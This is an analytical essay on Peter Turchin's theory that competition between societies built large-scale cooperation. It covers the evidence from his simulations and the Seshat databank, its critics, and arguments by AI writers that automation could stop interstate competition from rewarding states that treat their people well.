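# Peter Turchin's Ultrasociety and what competition between states may do to cooperation in the age of AI

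## Turchin's theory of how war produced large-scale cooperation

In *Ultrasociety*, the complexity scientist Peter Turchin explains how humans came to cooperate in societies of millions. The subtitle, *How 10,000 Years of War Made Humans the Greatest Cooperators on Earth*, is a fair summary of the thesis. Turchin's page for the book gives a publication date of 17 November 2015, though most people cite it as 2016. Turchin began as an ecologist studying rodents and bark beetles, and later applied the same mathematical methods to history. He helped found cliodynamics, which Walker, in *Peter Turchin — Why Societies Fall Apart*, describes as a field that tests historical theories with mathematics and big data. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have reasoned along similar lines, often without building on Turchin, that if rivalry between states shapes how people cooperate inside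 them, a technology that changes which states win may change that cooperation too.

Turchin wants to explain how people cooperate on a very large scale with others who are not their kin. He calls this ultrasociality in *The Puzzle of Human Ultrasociality*. It is easy to overlook because nearly everyone alive takes part in it. ProSocial World's *Review of "Ultrasociety"* (2016) repeats his estimate that the International Space Station took about three million people-years of work, compared with 400,000 for the Great Pyramid and 100,000 for the Colosseum. Most of the people who did that work never met. Ants also cooperate by the million, but the workers in a colony are close relatives. A worker that dies for the colony therefore still helps to spread genes like its own, whereas a soldier who dies for a country mostly helps strangers.

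In *Is War Creative*, Turchin illustrates the difficulty with army service. If enough people volunteer to fight an attacking enemy, everyone is safe, including those who stayed at home, but each volunteer risks death. A selfish person stays at home whatever others do, because one more soldier among millions makes no difference to the result, and a lone volunteer dies for nothing. A country of such people can't defend itself. Turchin calls this the cooperator's dilemma, and it also applies to voting and to obeying the law when nobody is watching.

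People volunteer anyway. Turchin's immediate explanation is that most of us have social emotions and follow rules because we think they are right. But this doesn't explain why free-riders' habits haven't crowded out everyone else's, since free-riders enjoy everything their cooperative neighbours produce without contributing.

### Selection within groups and between them

Turchin explains large-scale cooperation by cultural multilevel selection, in which learned traits and institutions spread or disappear through competition within and between groups. Examples include a norm of military service, a tax system, a legal code, a religion and a habit of despising cowards. People pass these traits on through teaching, imitation and law, so a society can keep them for centuries. The traits differ between societies, and some affect whether a society survives.

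In *Ultrasociety*, Turchin writes, "Competition within groups destroys cooperation; competition between groups creates cooperation." (The line is an epigraph to Post Carbon Institute's *Power in the Holocene*, a chapter on the rise of social inequality.) Inside a group, a shirker does better than a volunteer, and others may copy the shirker. But a society of shirkers can't raise an army, so it is at a disadvantage against more cooperative societies. Conquerors may kill its people or impose their own institutions, a larger neighbour may absorb it, or its people may adopt institutions that they see working across the border. Turchin and Gavrilets (2021), in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, count cultural exchange and selective imitation among the theory's key mechanisms alongside warfare, so the theory doesn't depend on killing.

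The groups can also be nested. In *Multilevel Selection II*, Turchin gives the example of a duke who would rather keep his province's taxes than send them to the king. Secession benefits the duke, but when most of the dukes secede, the kingdom dissolves into duchies, each weaker than a large neighbouring polity (Turchin's term for any independent political unit, from a village to an empire). The French part of the Carolingian empire broke up this way after the empire collapsed in the ninth century, first into duchies, then into counties, and in some regions into territories around single castles. The Capetian kings reunited the country from their base around Paris, subduing castles one at a time.

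### The arithmetic of cooperation

Whether cooperation gains or loses overall depends on the balance between the two levels, and biologists have a formula for it in the Price equation, after George Price. Applied to groups, it comes down to a condition. Cooperation spreads when

*between-group variance × strength of between-group selection > within-group variance × strength of within-group selection.*

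Between-group variance measures how much groups differ in their share of cooperators. Within-group variance measures how mixed each group is between cooperators and free-riders. The strength of between-group selection is the advantage a group gets from having more cooperators, and the strength of within-group selection is the disadvantage a cooperator has relative to free-riders in the same group.

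Two imaginary tribes have 100 people each. In one, 80 people cooperate; in the other, 20 do. Each person leaves on average one successor (a child, or someone who copies them), plus 0.5 times the share of cooperators in their tribe, minus 0.1 if they cooperate. In the more cooperative tribe, a cooperator leaves 1.3 successors and a free-rider 1.4. The tribe grows to 132, of whom 104 cooperate, so the cooperators' share falls from 80% to 78.8%. In the other tribe, a cooperator leaves 1.0 successor and a free-rider 1.1. That tribe grows only to 108, of whom 20 cooperate, so the cooperators' share falls from 20% to 18.5%.

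The share of cooperators has fallen within each tribe. But their share of the total population has risen from 50% to 51.7% (124 of 240 people), because the tribe that had more of them grew faster. If the tribes start with 60% and 40% cooperators under the same rules, the overall share falls instead.

| | Tribes start at 80% and 20% | Tribes start at 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the more cooperative tribe afterwards | 78.8% | 58.1% |
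| Share in the less cooperative tribe afterwards | 18.5% | 37.9% |
| Overall share afterwards (from 50%) | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Between-group variance × selection | 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.036 | 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 |
| Within-group variance × selection | 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.016 | 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.024 |

The 0.4 is the 0.5 that cooperation brings to the group minus the 0.1 that it takes away. With these payoffs, the break-even point is about 72% and 28%, so the tribes have to be very different before cooperation gains at all.

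The gain also doesn't last by itself. If the two tribes simply go on growing side by side, cooperators keep losing share inside each, and free-riders eventually take over both. Something has to keep the groups different from one generation to the next. Neighbouring groups end up with much the same genetic mixture because people marry across tribal lines and take captives. Learned traits blend less easily, because newcomers tend to pick up local customs and the locals shame or punish those who don't. An immigrant's genes enter the local pool unchanged, but the immigrant's children grow up speaking the local language. Turchin also stresses symbolic markers such as dialect, dress, tattoos and shared ritual, which let people recognise fellow members they have never met and keep the boundary between groups sharp.

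Turchin's 2011 paper *Warfare and the Evolution of Social Complexity* uses the condition to predict that large states should arise where culturally very different peoples meet, which makes between-group variance large, and where warfare between polities is intense, which makes between-group selection strong. The frontier between steppe nomads and settled farmers had both cultural difference and intense warfare for two thousand years from about 500 BCE. Turchin compared the fates of people in conquered cities and found that genocide was about ten times as common in steppe-frontier wars as in wars between culturally similar groups.

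Biologists have argued about this style of reasoning since the 1960s. Early believers in group selection, most notably V.C. Wynne-Edwards, assumed that animals act for the good of the group and ignored free-riders. W.D. Hamilton's work of 1964 explained much animal cooperation by kinship instead, Richard Dawkins popularised the gene's-eye view in *The Selfish Gene*, and group selection fell into disrepute. In *The Controversy over Multilevel Selection*, Turchin says he thinks opinion has swung back. By his estimate, most evolutionary scientists now regard the multilevel version either as useful or as valid but unimportant, because kin selection is a sufficient explanation. But Turchin is a partisan in this debate, and his estimate combines two rather different opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* still describes the subject as one of very active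 disagreement. The arithmetic of the two-tribe example is sound enough, but Turchin's argument depends on whether real societies differed enough, and destroyed or absorbed one another often enough, for the left-hand side of the condition to exceed the right-hand side.

### God-kings and after

Turchin thinks that war between societies produced large-scale cooperation over the last ten thousand years. He calls this process "destructive creation", reversing the economist Joseph Schumpeter's "creative destruction". *Review of Ultra Society* (Koyama, 2016) explains it as the spread of cooperative values through conquest and the destruction of rival cultures. Turchin accepts that no truly complex society arose without farming, but he argues that farming was not enough, because many regions farmed for millennia and had no complex societies until Europeans colonised them.

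War alone was not enough either. Turchin argues that its effect depends on how likely the losing group is to cease to exist, not on how many people die. People defeated in the mountains can retreat higher up and carry on as before, while those defeated on a plain have nowhere to go. He therefore expects war to build large states on flat, open land and to leave rugged country to small societies. The Inca empire, a large state in the Andes, does not seem to fit this prediction.

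The book also traces inequality, starting well before farming. Among chimpanzees, a strong male can dominate the troop. Early humans had stones, spears and later bows, which allowed a few weaker people to kill a bully together at little risk to themselves. Turchin calls his chapter on this "God Made Men, but Sam Colt Made Them Equal". Physical strength came to matter less and the ability to form coalitions more, and foraging bands became far more equal than the societies of other apes.

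Then war raised inequality again. As populations grew and societies collided more often, larger groups tended to beat smaller ones, but several thousand people can't reach a consensus by discussion as ten can. Turchin argues in *The Evolution of Hierarchy* that the only solution is a chain of coordinators. If each person deals with ten others at the next level down, six levels connect a million people and ten levels would connect everyone on Earth. Turchin insists that such a hierarchy is in itself only a way of moving information. But whoever sits at the centre has power, and unless something checks them they often use it to give orders and collect wealth. Chiefdoms and then the first states grew up in this way, with mass slavery, human sacrifice, and rulers who declared themselves gods. Koyama adds new weapons to the account, since chariots and cavalry favoured large organised armies and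 the rulers who could pay for them. He also finds Turchin merely suggestive on exactly how the technology produced the hierarchy. That seems right, because better weapons are far from enough to explain why rulers came to be treated as gods.

These states were fragile, and many did not outlive their founders. In a post in his *Blog Archive*, Turchin calls it a fundamental premise of the book that large differences in power, as between slave and owner or peasant and lord, are bad for cooperation. A despot can raise an army but can't make the soldiers care who wins. For a time this mattered little, presumably because the neighbours were despots too. On Turchin's account, horse riding changed this. From about 1000 BCE, riding and iron weapons spread through the Eurasian steppe, and mounted archers put the farming societies to the south under enormous pressure. The farmers could hold them off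 only with large armies, which required uniting peoples who had no language or ancestry in common.

Turchin traces the great religions and moral philosophies of the first millennium BCE, the period historians call the Axial Age, to this military pressure. In *Ten Thousand Years of the Third Way* (Wilson and Turchin, 2023), a conversation with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, he lists monotheism in the Near East, karmic retribution in North India and Confucianism in China as different responses to it. Each widened the circle of people who were owed decent treatment, and rulers gradually stopped claiming to be gods and began to profess a duty to their subjects. *Ultrasociety* contrasts the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser I, who boasted of the heavy yoke he laid on the conquered, with the Indian emperor Ashoka, who said that he governed for his people's welfare. Turchin attributes this change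 to competition between states rather than to kindness. Less despotic states got more cooperation from their people, and so they beat the others. He calls the overall pattern a Z-curve, in which inequality fell from apes to foragers, rose steeply to the god-kings, and then fell part of the way back, leaving even modern democracies much more unequal than a typical foraging band.

Turchin argues that war produced the god-kings and later led to their disappearance. This may invite suspicion, since a cause that explains opposite results can explain anything, but there is a coherent account of why the effect changed. Any hierarchy that could field a larger army had the advantage over leaderless villages, however cruel it was. Once every serious rival had a hierarchy too, states differed mainly in how willingly their people fought and paid taxes. If so, the turn away from despotism should follow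 the arrival of intense large-scale warfare in each region, and historians can date both. Turchin and his colleagues have since run statistical tests of this and related claims, most fully in his 2025 book *The Great Holocene Transformation*.

As states grew, battles became bloodier, but most people's lives became safer. Large states suppressed murder and banditry at home, and their wars moved to the frontiers, where a small part of the population fought. Turchin prefers to measure violence by each person's risk of violent death. By that measure, an empire that loses fifty thousand men in a campaign can still be safer than a village that loses five in a raid.

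Safety has its own cost in the theory. An empire that has beaten all its rivals no longer depends on cooperation to survive, so within-group competition meets less resistance. In a passage that ProSocial World quotes, Turchin describes elites who capture politics for their own benefit while everyone else gets poorer, until smaller and more cohesive neighbours begin to tear the empire apart. (Elsewhere he gives much of the blame to elite overproduction, a surplus of people who want elite positions over the positions available.)

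### Whether anything could replace war

Turchin calls war evil and says that humanity must abolish it. He says that readers who think he advocates war are confusing what has driven history with what ought to drive it. He does think some things are worse than war. If Germany had won its war against the Soviet Union, he writes, his parents would have died or he would have grown up as an illiterate farm slave.

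Turchin thinks that abolishing war carries a danger. In *Of Course War Is Evil*, he imagines visitors from Alpha Centauri who stop all wars between states. Things go well for a while. But because war no longer eliminates badly run states, elites begin to arrange matters for their own benefit, ordinary people stop cooperating with them, the elites fall out among themselves, and society eventually collapses into fighting between small bands. The early stages have plenty of precedents in the empires he describes. The last stage is more speculative, since those empires fell with hostile neighbours nearby, and his imaginary world has none.

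Turchin's remedy is peaceful competition between societies. When one reader pointed out that firms already compete without bloodshed, Turchin agreed that this was the point, because the employees of a failed company, unlike people killed in war, can find another job. He gives Wilson a more political example. In the United States and several Western European countries, the median wage has fallen for four decades relative to output per person. He proposes that different places try different cures, as Washington State did with a large rise in its minimum wage, and watch for side effects, so that other places can copy what works. He expects this to be slow, but much faster than unmanaged cultural evolution, which takes centuries.

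Turchin hopes that war will eventually make itself obsolete, as people extend to all of humanity the fellow feeling they once reserved for their tribe and later for people of their own religion. He thinks this will require institutions that punish aggressors because, he says, peaceful societies lose out to warlike ones once somebody invents war. One reader asked what would hold humanity together without an outside enemy, and Turchin said he didn't know, short of an attack by aliens. Another objected that a group of everyone is a contradiction, since groups define themselves partly by whom they exclude. Turchin replied that the long decline in violence was grounds for optimism.

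Turchin is more optimistic than the arithmetic of group selection supports. A single world polity would by definition have no between-group variance, so nothing would offset the free-rider's advantage. Turchin seems to recognize this, since he envisions many societies that cooperate to stop wars and otherwise go their own ways. Competition between them would then work mostly through imitation. A king who lost to the horse archers had no say in whether his institutions survived, but a government with stagnant wages can decline to copy a more successful neighbour, and the people who decide are often the elites who profit from existing arrangements. Turchin's example of elites who gave way is the United States between the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when reformers among them overcame the rest. By his account, the reformers acted because they feared a collapse at home, not because of competition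 with other societies.

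## Does the historical evidence support the theory, and does it hold today?

Turchin and various collaborators have tested the theory by simulating the Old World and running regressions on a databank of past societies. The tests provide fairly good support for the claim that war helped build large states, but much less for the claim that it made people more willing to cooperate, mostly because nobody has measured that willingness.

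### A simulated Old World

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres and simulated communities fighting over the farmland. Each community can have "ultrasocial" traits, such as a professional bureaucracy, formal schooling or a norm of trusting people outside one's own ethnic group, and military technologies, such as chariots and heavy cavalry. At the start, every farmed square is an independent polity, and only those bordering the Eurasian steppe have the military technologies, which then spread from neighbour to neighbour.

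Ultrasocial traits are costly, so communities lose them far more easily than they gain them. If a loss is fifty times as likely as a gain, only about 2% of the possible traits will be present at any time. In the model, only war can raise that figure, because ultrasocial traits make a polity stronger:

*power = 1 + β × average number of ultrasocial traits × number of squares,*

where β is a constant, and defenders on high ground get a bonus. An attack succeeds with probability (A − D)/(A + D), where A and D are the powers of attacker and defender, and it always fails if the attacker is weaker. So an attacker with three times the defender's power wins half the time. The winner annexes the square and may also replace the loser's institutions with its own. Replacement is likelier if the winner has more military technology and the land is flat.

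To test the simulation, the researchers mapped every polity larger than about 100,000 square kilometres, century by century, from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They then worked out how often each of 2,647 farmed squares lay inside such a polity in each of three eras, which gave 7,941 data points. The simulation explained 65% of the variation. In the simulation, as in reality, large states appeared first in Mesopotamia, Egypt and North China, and later in western Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. When the researchers stopped military technology from affecting how often conquerors replaced local institutions, the share of variation explained fell to 16%. It fell to 17% when they scattered the first weapons at random instead of placing them along the steppe, and to 48% when they ignored mountains.

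The 65% depends on favourable settings, though the model explained about half the variation or more across a broad range of settings. The 16% comes from a simulated world that still has plenty of war but makes it equally decisive everywhere. The comparison shows that the steppe frontier matters for predicting where large states stood, but it doesn't test war against trade, irrigation or religion as explanations. The researchers also used no historical data on ultrasocial traits. They assumed that such traits exist and that war spreads them, then checked the resulting map of empires against the historical one. If the steppe frontier favoured large states for some other reason, the map might look much the same.

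### Weapons, farming and the size of states

Testing war against other explanations requires data on much more than territory, so Turchin and colleagues built Seshat, a databank of past polities. They chose its 35 regions so that each part of the world would include places where complex societies arose early, late and in between. For each region, researchers record what they can about whichever polity held it at each century mark. The release used in the next two studies covers 373 societies.

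Large states can pay for better weapons, so state size might drive military technology rather than the reverse. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) combined 46 military technologies into a score for each region and century, and looked for conditions that predicted the score a century later. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes between East and West Eurasia, and the arrival of iron and cavalry all predicted it. Regions also tended to have scores similar to those of regions with related languages, and farm yields had a weaker effect. But a polity's own population, territory and administrative sophistication made no detectable difference. For example, polities on the Arabian Peninsula adopted much of the Eurasian package of military technologies around 300 CE, while they were still fairly small.

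The full model explains 96% of the variation in the score. Much of that is because a region's weapons usually resemble those it had a century before, but the model still explains 72% without this effect. The result makes it more reasonable to treat military technology as a cause of large states. It is weaker evidence about how the technology spread, because Turchin and colleagues did not separate invention from adoption, and they leave to later work the cases where an empire took over a region and brought its own weapons.

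*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) then tested 17 possible causes of complexity against one another, including farming, war, irrigation, trade, money, class divisions, public works and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. The researchers measured complexity by a society's scale, the number of levels in its hierarchies and how specialised its government was. They tried every combination of causes, more than 100,000 in all, to see which best predicted each measure a century later.

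Farming and war were the strongest predictors overall. The arrival of iron and cavalry had the largest effect on scale, hierarchy and government. Higher farm yields also increased all three, as did the number of years since a region took up farming, though its effect on government wasn't statistically significant. The broader weapons score predicted hierarchy and government, but its effect on scale wasn't significant. The other causes had no consistent effect. The researchers compared whole models using the Akaike information criterion, which measures how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra variables. By convention, a model that scores ten points worse than the best one has essentially no support. The best models that combined farming with public works, trade and similar functions scored between 23 and 63 points worse than the best models that combined farming with war.

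For scale, the winning equation is

*Scale next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × Scale − 0.04 × Scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry,*

plus random variation. Scale is logarithmic, so 6 corresponds to about a million people and 7 to ten million. Yield is in tonnes per hectare, and the last variable is 0 with neither technology and 2 with both. Take a region with a yield of two tonnes and 5,000 years of farming behind it. Without iron and cavalry, the equation settles at about 5.3, or roughly 200,000 people. With both, it settles at about 6.5, or 3 million, and it covers some 60% of the distance in the first three centuries. This fits the record reasonably well, since the first empires of more than three million square kilometres arose three or four centuries after cavalry reached each major part of Eurasia.

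Farming alone was not enough to produce large states. Of 88 regions where it was common by 500 BCE, 23% still had no large state by 1500 CE. Hawaii provides something close to an experiment on the effect of new weapons. At least four chiefdoms ruled the islands when Captain Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. Western weapons followed, and Kamehameha I soon used them to unite the archipelago.

I would not conclude from this that selection between societies did the work.

 

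Horses carry messages and supplies as well as archers, and iron improves ploughs as well as swords. Turchin and colleagues themselves explain the small territory of the Aztec empire, under 30,000 square kilometres, by the need to move troops and supplies on foot. If so, cavalry may have enlarged states partly by making distant provinces easier to hold, whether or not competition was eliminating rival societies. The regressions can't separate the two effects.

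### Size is not cooperation

An empire of slaves would score high on all three measures of complexity. Scale combines population, territory and the size of the largest town. Hierarchy counts levels of command and settlement. The government measure adds up eleven items, including professional soldiers, full-time bureaucrats, examinations, judges and courts. None of them measures whether soldiers fought willingly, whether people trusted strangers or how well the poor ate, so Tiglath-Pileser's Assyria and Ashoka's India could get similar scores.

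The weapons score has a related problem. It is a proxy for the intensity of war, and it correlates closely with a separate measure of that intensity. But Turchin and colleagues also say it captures a group's cooperative investment in its own defence, which is close to what they want to explain. The iron-and-cavalry variable is less prone to this problem, because mounted warfare began among stateless people on the steppe.

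In *The Great Holocene Transformation*, Turchin (2025) brings this work together and argues that competition between societies explains the whole change from foraging bands to states. He holds that this competition produced oppression and inequality as well as institutions that improved people's lives. This claim is more guarded than the subtitle of *Ultrasociety* and fits the data better. It also means that evidence of growing complexity can't by itself show whether people got oppression and inequality or better institutions.

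The book extends an earlier finding that the different aspects of complexity rise and fall together. In a sample of 536 polities, a single statistical dimension captures 79% of the variation. Critics led by Tosh disputed the 2018 version of this analysis, including what the share of variation proved. In *Reply to Tosh et al*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2018) answered that the critics had offered no evidence on that point and that such work requires engagement with history and archaeology. A more damaging dispute concerned gaps in Seshat. In 2021 a team including Turchin retracted a paper in *Nature* on moralising gods, after other researchers showed that its result depended on treating missing evidence as evidence of absence. The 2022 study instead fills gaps in its predictors with a range of plausible values, which is better practice but can't recover information that was never recorded.

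The history of religion provides the closest thing to a test of the theory's claim that competition between states made rulers less cruel. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*, found that warfare, supported by plentiful resources, played a major part in the rise of both complex societies and moralising religions. That fits Turchin's account of the Axial Age. But it doesn't show that rulers became less cruel, since a king may profess a religion that condemns cruelty without following it.

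In a 2026 preprint, Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues address cooperation more directly. They argue that as populations become denser, people can no longer rely on knowing one another and need institutional rules instead. Their model predicts that complexity grows with the sixth root of population, so a society a million times larger should be about ten times as complex. Data on hundreds of polities fit the prediction. But here too the researchers infer cooperation from large societies holding together, and fear can also hold a society together for a long time.

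### Historians, anthropologists and the need for group selection

Few historians have examined any of this, though they are best placed to find errors in it. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, a review essay on the 2025 book, Scheidel (2026) checked the twenty most recent works citing the 2013 simulation and found only one history dissertation and one archaeology paper. The rest came mostly from the social and natural sciences. Scheidel, a historian of the premodern world, is sympathetic to Turchin and blames both sides for this neglect. Many of his colleagues think that societies are too particular to compare by such measures. Turchin replies that unique societies can still have features in common, which is surely true, but it doesn't settle whether the right features were coded correctly in Seshat.

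Scheidel says he is not assessing the book's substance, but he raises one substantive objection, the Inca empire. Turchin and colleagues had pointed out that the only very large empire in the Americas arose where people had llamas to carry goods. Scheidel thinks llamas do little to explain so large and diverse an empire, and says the 2022 study glossed over the problem. One exception doesn't refute a statistical theory, but the Incas are a difficult one because they lacked both cavalry and flat land.

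The anthropologist Christophe Darmangeat (2026), in *Ultrasociety (Peter Turchin)*, criticizes the book for broad strokes, neglected definitions and too much storytelling, but he finds its central argument the most convincing part and calls cultural group selection a very serious hypothesis. Turchin had already argued, in an article published that July, that flexible working definitions are the most useful ones while a field is still building and testing its models. There he defines a society as a set of people engaged in sustained cooperation, and says that a polity's survival depends on cohesion "particularly among elites". That qualification matters because a state whose elites cooperate with one another and coerce everyone else might still survive war.

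Other critics doubt that the theory needs group selection. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) that applying the term to cultures adds little to what we ordinarily call history. Rulers design institutions on purpose, and they often force their soldiers to fight. The biologist's formula does add something, because it specifies when free-riders should win. But none of the three studies measures the quantities in it, such as how much neighbouring societies differed in their share of cooperators, so their results are compatible both with group selection and with deliberate action by ambitious rulers who had horses.

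Peter Richerson, a leading theorist of cultural evolution, made a friendlier version of this point in a comment on Turchin in *Can math explain history*. He suggested that peacemaking is as much a creative part of social evolution as war, since peacemakers invent the institutions that let former enemies live together. Turchin agreed. On this view, people first invent institutions, and war then helps determine which ones last.

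### Selection without conquest

None of these tests covers the period after 1900, and conquest has since become rare. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 and lost it within seven months. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that governments still attempt conquest, but few states since 1945 have disappeared because a neighbour annexed them. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193.

In the 2013 simulation, a polity with a power of 1 would lose 96% of the attacks launched by a neighbour with a power of 50. Yet Liechtenstein, a micro-state of about 40,000 people, has survived since abolishing its army in 1868. If a country can survive without any means of defending itself, war can hardly be selecting for countries whose people will fight.

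The survival of micro-states is not strong evidence against the theory. They contain a tiny share of humanity and depend on an international order that larger states maintain. Most are also well run, and the theory expects badly run states to disappear. Somalia is harder to explain. Its central government collapsed in 1991 and had no effective replacement for some two decades, yet no neighbour annexed the country. Selection by elimination, in which failed states disappear and successful ones take their place, seems to have become very weak.

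Selection by imitation continues. In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), the political scientists Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad found that, over two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when world power was less concentrated. They argue that leaders facing several strong rivals fear attack or coercion, and so promote technologies they might otherwise neglect. This competitive pressure, the push to adopt whatever keeps a state from falling behind, can operate without conquest. Two centuries contain only a few distinct distributions of world power, so the finding rests on less independent evidence than the number of countries suggests. But it shows how rivalry could still shape states that face little danger of extinction.

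But imitation selects for different traits than conquest does. When a conqueror replaced a society, any of its traits could disappear, including habits whose importance nobody had noticed. An imitator has to see what makes a rival successful, want it and be able to reproduce it. Weapons and machines are easier to copy than trust between strangers. Imitation also makes states more alike, which leaves less variation for selection to act on.

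The 2013 simulation takes this contrast to an extreme. In it, military technology spreads by copying and never disappears, while ultrasocial traits spread only through conquest. If conquest stopped, weapons would keep spreading and cooperative institutions would decay to their low starting level. The world since 1945 doesn't fit that pattern, since schools, courts and professional bureaucracies have spread very widely. The more likely explanation is that governments copy institutions as well as weapons, which Turchin's verbal theory allows but his simulation does not. Eighty years may also be too short for the decay to show.

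Japan did both in the nineteenth century, when its leaders feared the fate of other Asian countries. They introduced compulsory schooling in 1872, conscription in 1873 and a constitution modelled largely on Prussia's in 1889. In the first national election, in 1890, about one person in a hundred could vote.

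## How AI could change which states win

Japan's reformers introduced mass schooling and conscription because, in the 1870s, a strong state needed literate workers and a great many soldiers. Several writers on AI suspect that a strong state may before long need far fewer of either. Their argument has four steps:

1. States have to keep up with their rivals, or they lose wealth, influence and sometimes their independence.
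2. Until now, keeping up has required large numbers of willing soldiers, workers and taxpayers.
3. AI can increasingly do what those people do.
4. So competition between states may stop rewarding the ones that treat their people well.

Turchin doesn't make this argument, and most of the people who do came to it from other fields, but it fits his arithmetic. In the earlier example of two tribes with 80% and 20% cooperators, cooperators gained overall because a tribe's growth depended heavily on how many of them it had. The size of that effect was 0.5. If machines did most of the fighting and farming, the effect would shrink, and once it fell below about 0.28, cooperators would lose ground overall even though the tribes differed as much as before. This is an inference from combining the two lines of thought. The writers on AI mostly focus on how a state treats people whose cooperation it doesn't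 need, which is a slightly different question.

### Why states adopt what they might rather refuse

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, started from a dispute about the history of technology. Some scholars of the 1960s to 1980s wrote as if technology drove history by itself. A later generation studied inventions in detail and found that people argued and made choices at every step, so even the bicycle could have looked different. A well-known version of this view holds that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through", a point he repeats in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

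He means that any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Historians who study one place over a short period tend to miss this, because wars are rare in any one place and decade, though almost nobody escapes them over centuries. Governments also tend to react before anyone has beaten them, which Dafoe compares to engineers using a wind tunnel to reject a bad wing without crashing an aeroplane. This helps explain how competition could still shape states now that conquest is rare. Milner and Solstad's finding that rivalry speeds up the adoption of technology is consistent with this. Dafoe accepts that military competition has weakened a good deal.

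His main case is Japan before the reforms. The Tokugawa shoguns gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the samurai stayed at the top of the social order for some two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. The shoguns did hold back military technology for as long as foreigners let them, though Dafoe overstates how completely Japan forgot firearms, since farmers kept using them to scare animals off their crops. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that the shoguns had so long because Japan was surrounded by sea, and that a state on the open steppe would have had much less time.

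Others apply similar reasoning to AI. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), states put their own strength first because they can't count on anyone else to protect them, and the ability to automate labour could become the source of economic competitiveness. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that competition might bring about automation whether or not people benefit. It also calls non-coercive competition a major force for human progress. Competition can therefore help or harm people, depending on what makes a state strong.

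### Bronze, iron and a worked example

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe turned this into a model in *Anarchy as Architect*, published in International Studies Quarterly (2024). In international relations, "anarchy" means that there is no government above the states. In the model, each possible form of state has a level of competitiveness and a level of welfare for its people. New technology makes new forms possible. Competition then removes every form that falls too far behind the most competitive one, regardless of how good it is for people, who can choose only among the forms that remain.

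The historical cases that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine retell in their essay series The Intelligence Curse include the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze made very good weapons but was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have them, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm much of the population, so massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread out, and economic inequality fell.

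This agrees with Turchin's account of the first millennium BCE, but the history is more mixed. The later Assyrian kings had large armies with iron weapons, and they deported huge numbers of conquered people. Greek and Roman citizens fought as massed infantry, but they also owned slaves. In Turchin's own statistics, iron and cavalry are associated only with bigger states, not with fairer ones.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a state survives only if its strength is within one point of the strongest form available.

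| Form of state | Strength | Welfare | Survives before AI | Survives after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old form, harsher | 10 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Old form, kinder | 9 | 9 | Yes | No |
| AI form, harsher | 15 | 4 | Not yet possible | Yes |
| AI form, kinder | 12 | 10 | Not yet possible | No |

Before AI, both old forms survive and a society can have a welfare of 9. AI then makes possible a society with a welfare of 10, higher than any before it, and more strength than either old form. But the strongest form now has a strength of 15, so every form with a strength below 14 fails, and the only one left has a welfare of 4.

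Small changes to the numbers reverse this result. If a state could survive three points behind the leader, the kinder AI form would last. If AI had made only the kinder form possible, competition would have spread it and everyone would have gained. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if the strongest AI state is harsh and the margin for survival is narrow. That margin has looked wide since 1945, as Somalia's survival suggests, though a state with a large lead in AI weapons might narrow it again.

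### What states get from their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why AI might favour harsher states. The title refers to people losing influence over economies, culture and states as AI takes over the human role in running them. This could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

Kulveit and colleagues look at three things a state gets from its citizens. The first is tax. A government that depends on taxing its people's earnings has a reason to educate them and leave them free to invent things, and it loses much of that reason if most revenue comes from AI companies. The second is the service of soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside during a coup, so even a dictator has to keep them reasonably content. The third is the work of officials and judges, who apply the law with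 some discretion. Software could take over much of the work in all three cases, and rival states would push one another to let it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries held back to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might end up in the countries whose citizens had the least influence.

Their discussion of culture comes closest to Turchin. They write that harmful customs and ideologies can spread, but that a community whose customs ruin its people tends to lose to other communities, which limits the damage. They take this idea from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose work on cultural evolution Turchin also draws on, but they do not cite Turchin. If AI did the working and fighting, a state whose customs ruined its people could still win.

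David Duvenaud, a co-author, put the point about states more bluntly in an interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks civil liberties could become a handicap for states. Governments can tolerate protest today partly because most people have jobs to go to. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing to do but campaign for a larger share of what AI produced, he argues, a government that restricted protest might do better than one that allowed it.

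Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. Countries rich in natural resources often have worse governments, because rulers who can sell oil depend less on their citizens. Drago and Laine call the AI version of this problem the intelligence curse. It would also affect companies, which now pay well and offer benefits because skilled employees can leave. Drago and Laine rely on MacInnes and colleagues for the claim that states must choose a competitive structure, and on Ian Morris for the longer history. Morris argues that farming and then industry each changed which values worked best.

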